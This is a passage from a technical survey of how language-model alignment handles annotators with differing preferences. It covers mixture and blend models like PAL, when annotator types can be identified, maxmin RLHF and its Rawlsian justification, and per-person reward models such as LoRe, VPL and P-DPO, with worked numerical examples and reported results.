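A mixture can let each person belong partly to several types. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each person as a weighted blend of K prototype preferences, with non-negative weights that add up to one. All annotators' data train the prototypes and the representation of the responses, while each person's weights are learned from their own data. If each person had all their weight on a single prototype, PAL would reduce to an ordinary mixture.

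A weight of 0.7 means something different in a mixture than in PAL. Suppose the prototypes are a taste for brevity and a taste for detail, with reward differences of 2.2 in opposite directions. In a mixture, a weight of 0.7 on brevity is the probability that the annotator chooses brief answers 90 percent of the time rather than 10 percent, and more data will push it toward zero or one. In PAL, the weight describes the annotator's taste. Their reward difference is 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.3 × 2.2 = 0.88, so they choose the brief answer 71 percent of the time, and more data will leave the weight near 0.7. PAL can therefore represent people in the middle of a continuum, whom a mixture has to assign to one side or the other.

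However, PAL cannot represent tastes more extreme than its prototypes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it will not generalise to new users outside the range the prototypes span. In this example, PAL would assign a reward difference of at most 2.2 to a person whose actual difference is 4.

PAL works well when researchers build the types into the data. One experiment used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, relabelled so that most annotators preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. With two prototypes, PAL predicted 92.8 percent of new choices by people in the training data and, after ten comparisons each, 91.6 percent of choices by people it had never seen. An ordinary DPO model scored 58.9 and 55.4 percent on the same two groups. These conditions are close to ideal for a model based on types, because length is easy to measure and the annotators were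 perfectly consistent by design.

The original Reddit judgments are a harder test. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) tried one, five and ten prototypes on them in an earlier version of *PAL*. Accuracy for known annotators was 59.3, 59.7 and 59.5 percent, so more prototypes made almost no difference. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 of the Reddit annotators into two groups and trained a reward model for each. These models scored 53.2 and 52.7 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for a pooled model. All three are barely better than guessing, and the paper gives no margins of error.

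The Reddit data may have contained little disagreement. Chen and colleagues point out that the researchers who collected it gave annotators a strict rubric and kept only those who agreed with them often enough. This process removes minority types before anybody looks for them. The result is weak evidence about unfiltered populations, but it does show that a mixture can add nothing on a widely used dataset.

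### When the data can reveal types

Suppose 70 percent of anonymous annotators choose A over B, and each answers once. Perhaps everyone chooses A with probability 0.7. Or perhaps three quarters of them choose it 90 percent of the time and the rest choose it 10 percent of the time, since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 is also 0.7. As with the earlier 50–50 split, asking each person twice would tell these populations apart:

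| Population | A both times | One of each | B both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 70 percent of the time | 49 percent | 42 percent | 9 percent |
| Two opposed groups | 61 percent | 18 percent | 21 percent |

In both populations, two different annotators disagree 42 percent of the time, but in the second, people asked the same question twice disagree with themselves only 18 percent of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these two rates, here 24 points, is always half the variance between people's average answers, counting A as +1 and B as −1. Anonymous answers that split 70/30 are compatible with any variance from 0 to 0.84. The calculation assumes that people answer afresh the second time, so an annotator who remembers and repeats their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

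Anonymous choices can reveal more when annotators compare many responses. With five responses, a mixture of two types has ten pairs and nine unknowns, which are four reward differences for each type and one share. With four responses there are six pairs and seven unknowns, so the pairs can't determine everything. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that a two-type Bradley-Terry mixture over at least five responses is *generically identifiable*. This means that, for almost all parameter values, the choice probabilities for all the pairs determine both reward functions and the shares, apart from which type we call type 1. The exceptions have probability zero if the parameters are drawn at random.

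One important exception is when half the annotators have exactly the opposite rewards to the other half, so that a reward of 2 in one group is −2 in the other. Annotators then split 50–50 on every pair, just as they would if nobody had a preference. Chidambaram and colleagues use this case to prove that single binary choices cannot in general identify the distribution of preferences, even from infinitely many people.

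Unequal groups can cause the same problem. Suppose 70 percent of a population have one taste and 30 percent have the opposite taste. If the larger group chooses one response over another with probability q, the smaller group does so with probability 1 − q, and the overall probability is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. A population in which 40 percent have the first taste and 60 percent are indifferent to everything gives the same result, since 0.4q + 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.3 + 0.4q. The two populations match on every pair, however many items there are, even though only the first contains a strongly opposed minority.

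Exact mirror images are unlikely in practice, but near mirror images produce nearly identical data, and telling them apart could take an enormous sample. The theorem also assumes that we know every pair's choice probability exactly. Zhang and colleagues leave open the case of more than two types. In their September 2026 survey, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Fang, Han and colleagues still call such mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze".

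Offering a third response makes divided annotators distinguishable from indifferent ones. Suppose half the annotators give three responses rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half reverse them. Both halves choose the middle response 12 percent of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would choose it a third of the time. Citing an earlier econometrics theorem, Chidambaram and colleagues show that one choice among three responses per person is enough to identify the distribution. The result requires infinitely many people, sufficiently varied responses and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

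Language model data rarely include every pair of a fixed set of items, because each prompt has its own responses. But if reward depends on shared features such as length and tone, comparisons on different prompts all provide evidence about the same few weights. The mirror-image problem remains, because it applies to weights as well as rewards. To solve it, developers need several judgments linked to the same person or choices among more than two responses. PRISM and Community Alignment have both, but a developer who converts them to anonymous pairs loses most of the information that could reveal the types.

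### How many comparisons it takes to place one person

Even if we know the types perfectly, we may not know which one a particular person belongs to. Suppose that on pairs that divide the types, type 1 chooses A with probability 0.75 and type 2 with probability 0.25. Every choice of A then multiplies the odds of type 1 by three, and every choice of B divides them by three. Starting from even odds, we need A to lead by about 2.7 choices to reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent confidence:

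log 19 / log 3 ≈ 2.7

A member of type 1 extends the lead by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per comparison on average. Reaching odds of 19 to 1 therefore takes about five or six informative comparisons (2.7 / 0.5 = 5.4).

Most comparisons may not help us infer which type a person belongs to. For example, both types may prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one. If the types disagree on only one pair in ten, we need about 54 comparisons.

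PRISM's participants gave a median of 19 comparisons. If the types disagree on one pair in ten, about two of those comparisons are informative, which typically leaves the odds on a participant's type near 3 to 1. Nineteen would be enough only if the types disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs. Community Alignment's median of 67 is just above the 54 needed, partly by design, since its responses were meant to express diverse values.

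These figures are averages, and some annotators need more comparisons. After five informative comparisons, only 63 percent of annotators have reached odds of 19 to 1 in favour of their true type. Getting 95 percent of annotators to those odds takes 17 informative comparisons, or 170 in total if one pair in ten is informative. Members of small types, whom a mixture is supposed to help, are the hardest to place because the odds start against them. If a type makes up a tenth of the population, placing one of its members with the same confidence takes nine or ten informative comparisons on average.

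Uncertainty about each person's type matters less for describing a population than for serving individuals. A soft mixture can estimate the types quite well from 1,500 people whose membership is uncertain, because it combines weak evidence from all of them. Hard assignment is affected more, because it treats every 3-to-1 guess as certain. A developer who wants to give each person the right model has to resolve the uncertainty, usually by asking for more comparisons.

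### Guarantees for clustering

Several theorems give conditions under which an algorithm will find the annotator types from limited data, but preference datasets only partly meet those conditions.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, consider n users who belong to r types and compare the same m items. Their algorithm first counts each user's wins minus losses for every item. With 100 items, this condenses 4,950 possible pairs into 100 much less noisy numbers. The algorithm clusters users by these numbers, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to each cluster. It accurately estimates the preferences of almost all users if each type provides roughly

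r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)²

comparisons. With equally common types and at least as many users as items, this works out at about r² × log m × (log n)² per person, up to a constant. Doubling the number of types therefore quadruples the data needed from each person, while adding users or items raises it only slowly. A few misplaced users do little harm, since the fitted preferences stay close to the truth when a cluster is only approximately correct.

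*Preference Completion* (2015) shows how much shared structure reduces the number of comparisons each person must provide. It assumes that the table of everyone's rewards for every item has low rank, meaning that each person's row is a combination of r basic patterns. A population with r types satisfies this because its table has at most r different rows. If there are as many users as items, each person needs to provide about 2r comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Without shared structure, the number would grow with the number of items. But both theorems assume that people judge a common set of items, and PRISM's participants almost never did.

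Guarantees based on features suit language models better. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, study fixed datasets in which each user's reward is a weighted sum of d features and everyone in a cluster has exactly the same weights. Their algorithm estimates each user's weights, then combines the data of users whose estimates are close enough. The bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one is proportional to

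√d × (1 + g × √N) / √λ

Here g is the threshold for treating two users as similar, N is the number of comparisons that come from people with different preferences, and λ measures how much information the combined data contain about the feature they cover worst. If nobody in the cluster compared a formal answer with a casual one, λ is close to zero and the guarantee is useless, even with plenty of data about length.

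A loose threshold brings in more data but also more people whose preferences differ from the user's. If the clusters are clearly separated, a strict enough threshold excludes all outsiders, and the user benefits from the rest of their cluster's data without the bias. If tastes vary smoothly, no such threshold exists, because even the user's nearest neighbours differ slightly. Liu and colleagues show that when a dataset neglects some features, one new comparison chosen to cover them can be worth as many as d of the old ones. Developers who can go back to their annotators may therefore do better to ask a few well-chosen questions than to collect many more ordinary comparisons.

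Chen and colleagues also prove that the data PAL needs from each person grow with the number of prototypes, K, and not with D, the number of dimensions used to represent a response. The proof assumes a linear representation, responses drawn uniformly at random, and at least on the order of D² annotators. For a representation with 1,000 dimensions, that is around a million people, compared with 1,500 in PRISM. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and PAL learned the planted length preferences with far fewer annotators. For datasets of the current size, though, the evidence that blends can be learned comes from such experiments, not the theorem.

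## The case for maximising the worst-off type's reward

A fitted mixture may show that a fifth of annotators want something different from the rest, but a developer with a single policy still has to decide how much weight to give that fifth. The maxmin objective gives priority to whichever type would otherwise do worst.

### Rawls, Sen and Harsanyi

The moral argument comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their own class, talents or values, and argued that they would accept only inequalities that benefit the worst-off. Someone who might be in the minority has a strong reason to make the minority's position as good as possible.

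Amartya Sen studied such rules formally in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970, expanded in 2017). Chakraborty and colleagues cite Sen for the egalitarian rule that society should maximise the minimum utility of its members. Sen also examined what information each rule needs. Maxmin only requires comparing how well off people are, whereas maximising the average only requires comparing the sizes of their gains and losses. This is why adding 5 to all of type B's rewards in the earlier example changed the maxmin choice but not the choice that maximised the average.

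The economist John Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that if you have an equal chance of being anyone, the rational choice is the one with the highest expected utility, which is everyone's average utility. In the earlier example, that is the brief response, which has the highest average reward. Harsanyi later objected that maxmin treats the worst outcome as if it were certain, so someone who followed it would turn down a much better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

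Rawls thought maxmin reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above a secure minimum, and could face outcomes they would find intolerable. A dispute over the length of an answer hardly meets these conditions, but they are more plausible when one annotator type finds a response demeaning or dangerous. Rawls was also concerned with goods such as rights and income, not satisfaction, so a low score from a reward model isn't in itself an injustice in his sense.

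Harsanyi's argument supports maximising average reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that standard RLHF and DPO generally fail to do this when preferences differ, so the argument doesn't justify the pooled reward model either.

### Why a type's share drops out

Let R_u be the expected reward of type u under some policy. The two objectives are

average: share₁ × R₁ + share₂ × R₂ + … + share_K × R_K

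maxmin: the smallest of R₁, R₂, …, R_K

Maximising average reward weights each type by its share of the population. Maxmin ignores these shares, so a type with 1 percent of the population counts as much as one with 99 percent.

In the earlier example, maxmin picked the balanced response, which gives types A and B rewards of 2 and 1.5. A policy can raise the lower reward by varying its answers. The thorough response gives A and B rewards of 0.5 and 3, so a policy that chooses it one time in six and the balanced response otherwise gives both types an expected reward of 1.75. No policy can raise one type's expected reward above that without lowering the other's. This policy also maximises the average reward when A and B count equally, so maxmin behaves here as if the population were split 50/50, although the real split is 80/20. Its implicit weights depend on the rewards, not on how many people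 belong to each type.

One practical reason to ignore types' shares of a dataset is that they depend on whom the developer recruited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences. If a developer recruits too few older people, pooling gives their preferences too little weight. Maxmin avoids this problem if the developer can still learn those preferences from the data.

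### What the impossibility theorem proves

*MaxMin-RLHF* was the first to turn the maxmin rule into a method for training language models when annotator types are latent. It begins with a theorem about how pooled reward models fail.

Chakraborty and colleagues define the diversity between two types as the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For one pair of responses, this is the difference between the two types' probabilities of choosing the same response. In the earlier example, the four-fifths majority chose the brief answer 90 percent of the time and the minority chose it 10 percent of the time, so the diversity is 0.8. The pooled probability of 0.74 is 0.64 away from the minority's and 0.16 away from the majority's. Each distance is the diversity multiplied by the share of people outside that type (0.8 × 0.8 for the minority and 0.8 × 0.2 for the majority).

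A lemma converts this gap in probabilities into a gap in rewards. It assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of the response's features, and states that for a type u

distance between pooled and type-u weights ≥ ε × (1 − share of u) / (4D)

D is an upper limit on the size of the feature vector. It appears because a small change in the weights can alter choice probabilities a lot when the features are large. With two types, ε is the diversity between them. With more, ε is u's distance from some reference type minus the largest distance of any other type from that reference type. If another type is as far from the reference type as u is, ε is zero and the lemma gives no bound. A type therefore has the largest guaranteed mismatch when it is both unusual and rare.

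The theorem then considers the alignment gap. This is the reward that type u would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus the reward it gets from the policy trained on the pooled model, after subtracting the penalty for drift from both. The published bound is

alignment gap ≥ [λ / (64 × β² × L)] × ε × (1 − share of u) / D²

β is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty keeps every policy closer to the starting model, so the guaranteed gap is smaller. λ measures how well the features distinguish responses in the direction they cover worst, and L is one divided by the smallest probability that a policy assigns to any response.

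The printed formula is stronger than its proof supports. The last step of the proof squares the lemma's bound, so ε × (1 − share of u) should also be squared, which turns 0.64 into 0.41 in the example. The size of L matters more than this correction because it makes the guaranteed loss practically zero, though still positive. A policy that can produce N different responses must give at least one of them a probability of 1/N or less, so L is at least N, and a language model can write an enormous number of texts. The theorem therefore identifies who is likely to lose from pooling but gives almost no indication of how much they lose.

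"Impossibility" here means that no single reward function fits every type when the types disagree. Choosing maxmin in response also requires a moral argument, because a maxmin policy is still a single policy and leaves an alignment gap for at least one type whenever the types' ideal policies differ. If the aim were only to eliminate these gaps, the theorem would be a reason to give each type its own policy.

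### The training loop and its first tests

Once expectation-maximisation has produced a reward function for each type, the training loop repeatedly finds the type with the lowest expected reward and updates the policy to raise it. The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the usual penalty for drift. In the example with types A and B, a policy that starts with brief answers gives type B a reward of zero, so the first updates favour B. When A has the lower expected reward, the updates switch to A. Ideally the policy settles where raising either type's reward would make the other type the worst-off.

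Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this with GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. They built two groups into the data, with 80 percent of the preferences favouring positive sentiment and 20 percent favouring brevity. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while maxmin produced short, positive reviews. Compromise is easy here because a short review can be as positive as a long one.

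The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The researchers created three pairs of groups with opposed preferences. In one pair, they instructed GPT-4 to prefer answers that an elementary school pupil could understand for one group, and answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand for the other. Each training set mixed 30 simulated users from one group with 30 from its opposite. By the fourth iteration, the clustering had put all 60 users in the correct group. This shows that the algorithm can recover two sharply opposed groups when they exist, but it isn't evidence that real annotators form such groups.

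The researchers then varied the group sizes and measured how well a pooled reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the pooled model predicts the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. A developer could easily miss this, because accuracy weighted by group size is about 0.69 at both 1:1 and 10:1.

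GPT-4 compared the final policies' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. On the dataset contrasting friendly, humorous answers with unfriendly ones, the maxmin policy had an average win rate of 56.67 percent across the two groups. The pooled policy averaged 54.24 percent when trained on equal groups and 50.50 percent when trained at a ratio of 10:1, where its win rate for the minority was 45 percent.

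Comparing maxmin with pooling at 10:1 overstates maxmin's advantage, because Chakraborty and colleagues report one maxmin result per dataset and describe its training users as evenly split. The fair comparison is with pooling at 1:1, where maxmin's advantage is 2.4 points. A win rate from 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points. The advantage is small but fairly consistent in direction, since maxmin beat pooling at 1:1 for both groups in all three datasets.

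The experiment also doesn't show whether the gain comes from taking the minimum or from fitting separate reward functions. To test this, one could fit the same types and train a second policy on their average reward. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, found a large gain from separation alone. They simulated 60 annotators in three planted groups, clustered the data and fitted a reward model to each cluster, without training a policy or using a maxmin objective. Accuracy rose from 46.9 to 67.9 percent, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points.

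### When the worst-off type is also rare

Maxmin does not weight types by their share of annotators, but that share still affects how well each type's reward function can be estimated. A type that makes up 1 percent of annotators supplies only about 1 percent of the comparisons, so maxmin may end up optimising for a badly estimated preference.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the two groups approached parity under maxmin only once the minority reached roughly 20 percent. Their alternative trains a layer of features on everyone's data, gives each group its own weights on those features, and then applies the same maxmin objective. If both groups like concise reviews, for example, the majority's data help the model learn what the minority wants. With a 1 percent minority, this raised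 the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for maxmin with the true rewards.

Results were mixed on school maths problems, where the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, Socratic explanations. The shared features more than doubled the score, from 0.137 to 0.288, when the minority was 5 percent of the data, but ordinary maxmin did better at 15 and 20 percent. A plausible reason is that sharing reduces noise but also pulls the minority's reward toward the majority's, and the noise reduction matters less once the minority has enough data of its own. The groups in both tasks were again artificial, and the algorithms were given the group labels.

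### Softening the minimum

Always updating toward the worst-off group discards what the other groups' rewards could contribute. Several later methods shift weight toward that group gradually.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to DPO, so they need no separate reward models. They minimise the loss of the group whose choices the policy predicts worst. At each step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by an exponential of its loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, a step size of 1 gives them weights of about 60 and 40 percent. The method requires known groups. It adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the policy can answer groups differently, which avoids some of the conflict of giving everyone the same answer.

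Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating a country's most popular answer as the preferred response and a random alternative as the rejected one. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country. The answers came from real people, but those people were not comparing language model responses, and the researchers grouped them by nationality. They acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative, and that it offers little when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

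Groups often differ in how hard they are to learn. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports that when every group got the same training budget, the model matched every group's answers better than before, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened. Someone who wants equality would object to the wider gap. A follower of Rawls could accept it because the worst-served group also gained, unless another way of training would have helped that group more.

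Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, measured how maximising the lowest group's reward can reduce overall alignment. Their adaptive weighting method keeps a running average of each group's past reward and gives more weight to groups with lower averages. If two groups average 0.7 and 0.8, their weights are about 73 and 27 percent. They compared this method with plain averaging and with maximising the minimum on survey questions, where the groups were countries in one dataset and American demographic groups in the other. Adaptive weighting raised the worst group's score by up to 28 percent over averaging, and in most settings it also achieved better overall alignment than maximising the minimum.

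In one test, Llama-3.2-3B ranked survey answers for the American groups. The minimum rule gave the worst-off group a reward of 0.294, against 0.285 under adaptive weighting, but lowered the average from 0.499 to 0.434. Judged by average utility, as Harsanyi proposed, the minimum rule did worse. The rewards came from a model trained to predict survey answers, so this too is only indirect evidence about annotators.

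*TriAlign* (2026) instead adds a term based on Nash social welfare, the product of the groups' rewards. Doubling one group's reward offsets halving another's, so a rise from 1 to 2 makes up for a fall from 4 to 2. In the example with types A and B, the products are 0 for the brief response, 3 for the balanced one and 1.5 for the thorough one. The balanced response wins, as it does under maxmin, but under Nash welfare a large enough gain for a better-off type could outweigh a small loss for the worst-off.

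### Combining finished policies

Maxmin training is expensive because the reinforcement learning has to serve several reward models at once. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid this by training one policy for each objective and combining the finished policies. They prove that the best maxmin policy, after a normalisation of the rewards, gives each response a probability proportional to

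π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … × π_K^w_K

where π_k is the probability that policy k gives the response and the weights w add up to one. Multiplying favours responses that every policy finds acceptable. Suppose one policy gives the brief, balanced and thorough responses with probabilities of 70, 29 and 1 percent, and another gives them with 1, 29 and 70 percent. With equal weights, the combined policy gives the balanced response 63 percent of the time. The algorithm finds the weights from sampled responses, without further reinforcement learning.

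Wang and colleagues normalise each reward function by subtracting the highest penalised reward that a policy trained for it alone could achieve. Maximising the minimum normalised reward is the same as minimising the largest alignment gap, so training favours the type with the largest gap rather than the type with the lowest original reward. Adding 5 to all of type B's rewards has no effect, because the amount subtracted also rises by 5. The subtraction gives the types a common zero point, which comparisons cannot supply, but it relies on the moral convention that types are equally well off when each has its own ideal policy.

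Wang and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, whose labels come from real people, with Qwen 2.5-7B as the starting model. They split the data into helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so the "groups" were criteria and not types of annotator. Language models judged the results. The figures below are each method's lowest win rate against the starting model across the three criteria:

| Method | Weak penalty for drift | Strong penalty for drift |
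|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Equal-weight merging of the three policies | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF came last on the measure it is meant to maximise. It used existing public reward models, which may not have matched the data or the judges, so the comparison doesn't refute the objective. But it shows that maximising the lowest estimated reward doesn't always give the best worst-case result in practice.

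### A test with real people

None of these experiments inferred types from real annotators' comparisons and then asked those people whether a maxmin policy served them better. The closest test predates MaxMin-RLHF and applied maxmin to individuals instead of types. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom and put them in small groups to write opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on, and a reward model predicted how much each member would agree with each one. The system then used a social welfare function to pick a statement. One version picked the statement with the highest average predicted agreement, and a "Rawlsian" version picked the one that maximised the lowest predicted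 agreement in the group.

Participants' ratings of the chosen statements showed no reliable difference between the welfare functions, either in average agreement or in the agreement of the person who agreed least, whom the Rawlsian rule is meant to help. Perhaps the drafts were too similar for the rules to pick very different ones, or the predictions were too rough to identify who was likely to disagree. When nearly everyone likes one statement, both rules will often pick it. Maxmin can make a difference only if people's preferences conflict, the available responses reflect that conflict, and the reward model can identify who would lose out.

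## The case for a reward model for each person

Averaging and maxmin both choose one policy for people who disagree. An assistant that talks to one person at a time can often avoid that choice by answering people differently. In the earlier 70/30 example, doing so raised the best achievable average reward from 1.2 to 1.9.

A mixture can also give different people different answers, but those answers suit each person only as well as the assigned type describes them. Suppose people's tastes for brevity, measured as the reward difference between a brief answer and a thorough one, are spread evenly from −3 to 3. Two types would be at about −1.5 and 1.5. Someone with a taste of 0.1 chooses the brief answer 52 percent of the time, but the mixture would assign this person to the type at 1.5, which chooses it 82 percent of the time. With six types, everyone could be within 0.5 of the nearest one.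 But people also differ over tone, formality and much else, and six levels on each of five independent dimensions make 7,776 types, more than twice the number of annotators in Community Alignment. A personalised model could describe each person with five numbers.

Pooling may also favour some people over others. In *Personalisation within bounds*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) describe ordinary RLHF as "implicit personalisation" to whoever labels the data. They cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80 percent. They argue that if a model is going to reflect particular people's tastes, it might as well reflect those of its users.

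### The low-rank formula

A separate reward model for each person would need far more data than anyone provides. Low-rank reward modelling reduces the problem by assuming that everyone's reward combines the same few ingredients in different amounts. For person u, prompt x and response y,

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 × b_1(x, y) + w_u2 × b_2(x, y) + … + w_uK × b_K(x, y)

Everyone shares the basis functions b_1 to b_K, and each person has their own weights w. Suppose K = 2 and response A scores 2 higher than response B on the first basis function and 1 lower on the second. A person with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has a reward difference of 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1 and chooses A 75 percent of the time. A person with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has a difference of −0.4 and chooses A 40 percent of the time.

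*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. An existing reward model converts each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, and each basis function is a weighted sum of them. The algorithm learns the basis functions and everyone's weights together, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It averages the loss over each person's comparisons first, so people who supply more data don't count for more. For a new person, the algorithm freezes the basis functions and fits only that person's K weights. Even eight weights are difficult to estimate from 19 comparisons, which are far too few to estimate 4,096.

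The basis functions don't have to be learned. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) start with 41 readable attributes, such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical". To score a response on "emotional", they measure how much an instruction to be an emotional assistant raises the response's probability under a small language model. A person's weight on an attribute is proportional to the total difference in score between the responses they chose and the ones they rejected. This requires no training, and people can read their own profiles, but the method will miss any taste that isn't on the list.

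A reward model only scores responses, so a developer still needs a way to produce them. The simplest way is to generate several responses and show the one with the highest personal reward. Kim and colleagues instead use the person's seven largest weights to adjust a large model's probabilities for each next word, without changing the model.

### Types and pooling as special cases

Pooling and types both fit inside the low-rank formula:

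| Model | Restriction on the weights |
|---|---|
| Pooled | Everyone has the same weights |
| Types | Each person has a weight of 1 on one basis function and 0 on the rest |
| Blends, as in LoRe and PAL | Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to one |
| Signed weights | None |

If everyone has the same weights, the formula gives everyone the same reward function, however many basis functions it contains. If each person's weight is all on one basis function, each basis function is the reward function of one type.

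*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* models each person's weights as population weights plus a personal deviation, so setting every deviation to zero gives a single pooled reward model for everybody. The training objective penalises large deviations, which keeps the weights of someone with only a few comparisons close to the population's unless those comparisons strongly favour different weights.

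A developer could therefore fit the general model and look at how people's weights are distributed. Tight clusters would suggest that people fall into types, and weights that all sit at a single point would suggest pooling everyone's data. A smooth spread is harder to interpret, because weights estimated from a few comparisons per person vary even when the true weights are identical.

### Why the sign of a weight matters

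Suppose there is one basis function, which rewards brevity, and each person's weight on it can't be negative. One person can care more about brevity than another, but nobody can dislike it. Everyone with a positive weight will rank all responses in the same order. Allowing negative weights fixes this, since a weight of −1 reverses the ranking.

Non-negative weights can do the same with a second basis function that rewards length. If weights must add up to one, putting 0.75 on brevity and 0.25 on its opposite is equivalent to a signed weight of 0.5 on brevity. This approach needs an extra basis function for each taste that people hold in both directions, and it shares PAL's limit on extreme tastes.

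*Reward Basis Decomposition* tested this on 60 artificial users with assigned likes and dislikes. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 50.9 percent of held-out choices, about the same as guessing, while the version with signed weights predicted 89.0 percent. With two basis functions, LoRe reached 88.8 percent.

Signed weights make the basis functions harder to interpret. Suppose a person has a weight of 3 on brevity and 1 on formality. We could replace these basis functions with their sum and their difference, and give the person weights of 2 and 1. Every reward would stay the same, so we can't determine from the data which pair is the real one. A developer can interpret a person's complete reward function, but shouldn't label a single basis function "politeness" and draw conclusions about the people who have high weights on it.

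### Inferring a hidden vector from a few comparisons

Variational preference learning, which Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, trains a neural network to do the work of fitting a newcomer's weights. It has two parts:

1. An encoder reads several of a person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over a hidden vector z, which summarises what the person seems to like.
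2. A reward model takes a value of z drawn from that distribution, together with a new response, and outputs a reward.

The two parts train together to maximise

expected log-probability of the person's choices given z − KL(distribution of z given the comparisons, prior distribution of z)

The KL term, which uses the same divergence as the penalty for drift, keeps the encoder's inferences about a person weak unless stronger ones improve the predictions. When Poddar and colleagues randomly flipped half the answers given to the encoder, so that they carried no information, the model did about as well as a pooled one. The method needs no personal details beyond the comparisons, and the encoder can process a new person's answers without retraining.

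The reward model can combine z with a response in any way the network can learn, so it is more flexible than the low-rank formula. But it doesn't give the formula's simple account of how much weight each person puts on each feature of a response.

Comparisons don't determine the scale of rewards, so the model may learn a range of 0 to 100 for one value of z and 0 to 1 for another. This makes it hard to train a single policy that takes z as an input, because the people with the largest rewards dominate the training. Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that this person would prefer the response to a randomly drawn alternative, which is a Borda count for each person. Within one person's Bradley-Terry model, this count ranks responses in the same order as the rewards, so the usual objection to the Borda count doesn't apply. It discards differences in how strongly people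 care, which matters only if someone later compares rewards between people.

The language experiments used artificial users, such as one who always preferred the more helpful response and another who always preferred the more honest response. The hidden vectors formed a cluster for each user, which shows that the encoder can recover differences built into the artificial users. The experiments assumed that a new user would answer questions from a fixed survey, and Poddar and colleagues leave learning from ordinary conversation to future work.

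### A learned prefix for each person

Personalised direct preference optimisation (P-DPO) does without a separate reward model. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, learn a short user embedding for each person, which is a sequence of vectors placed before the prompt. The language model processes these vectors as if they were extra words, although they needn't correspond to any real ones. In the simplest version,

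embedding for person u = generic embedding + offset for person u

Training minimises α times a personal loss plus (1 − α) times a generic loss. The personal loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the person's embedding in front of the prompt. The generic loss uses the same comparisons but puts the generic embedding in front of every prompt, as if one unknown person had made every choice. A newcomer gets the generic embedding, so the model treats them much as a model trained with ordinary DPO would.

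An embedding of ten vectors contains thousands of numbers, far more than most people's comparisons can determine. Li and colleagues therefore offer a version in which each embedding is a weighted combination of K shared ones. Types and pooling are special cases of this version too. However, the language model doesn't respond linearly to its input, so an embedding halfway between "brief" and "thorough" may not produce medium-length answers. In the low-rank formula, by contrast, a halfway reward is exactly the average of the two rewards.

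### Adapting without stored parameters

Another option is to give a model the person's past comparisons as part of its input and have it predict their next choice. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a transformer to do this for many people. It can then adapt to a new person without changing any parameters. If a person's tastes change, replacing the old comparisons with recent ones is enough.

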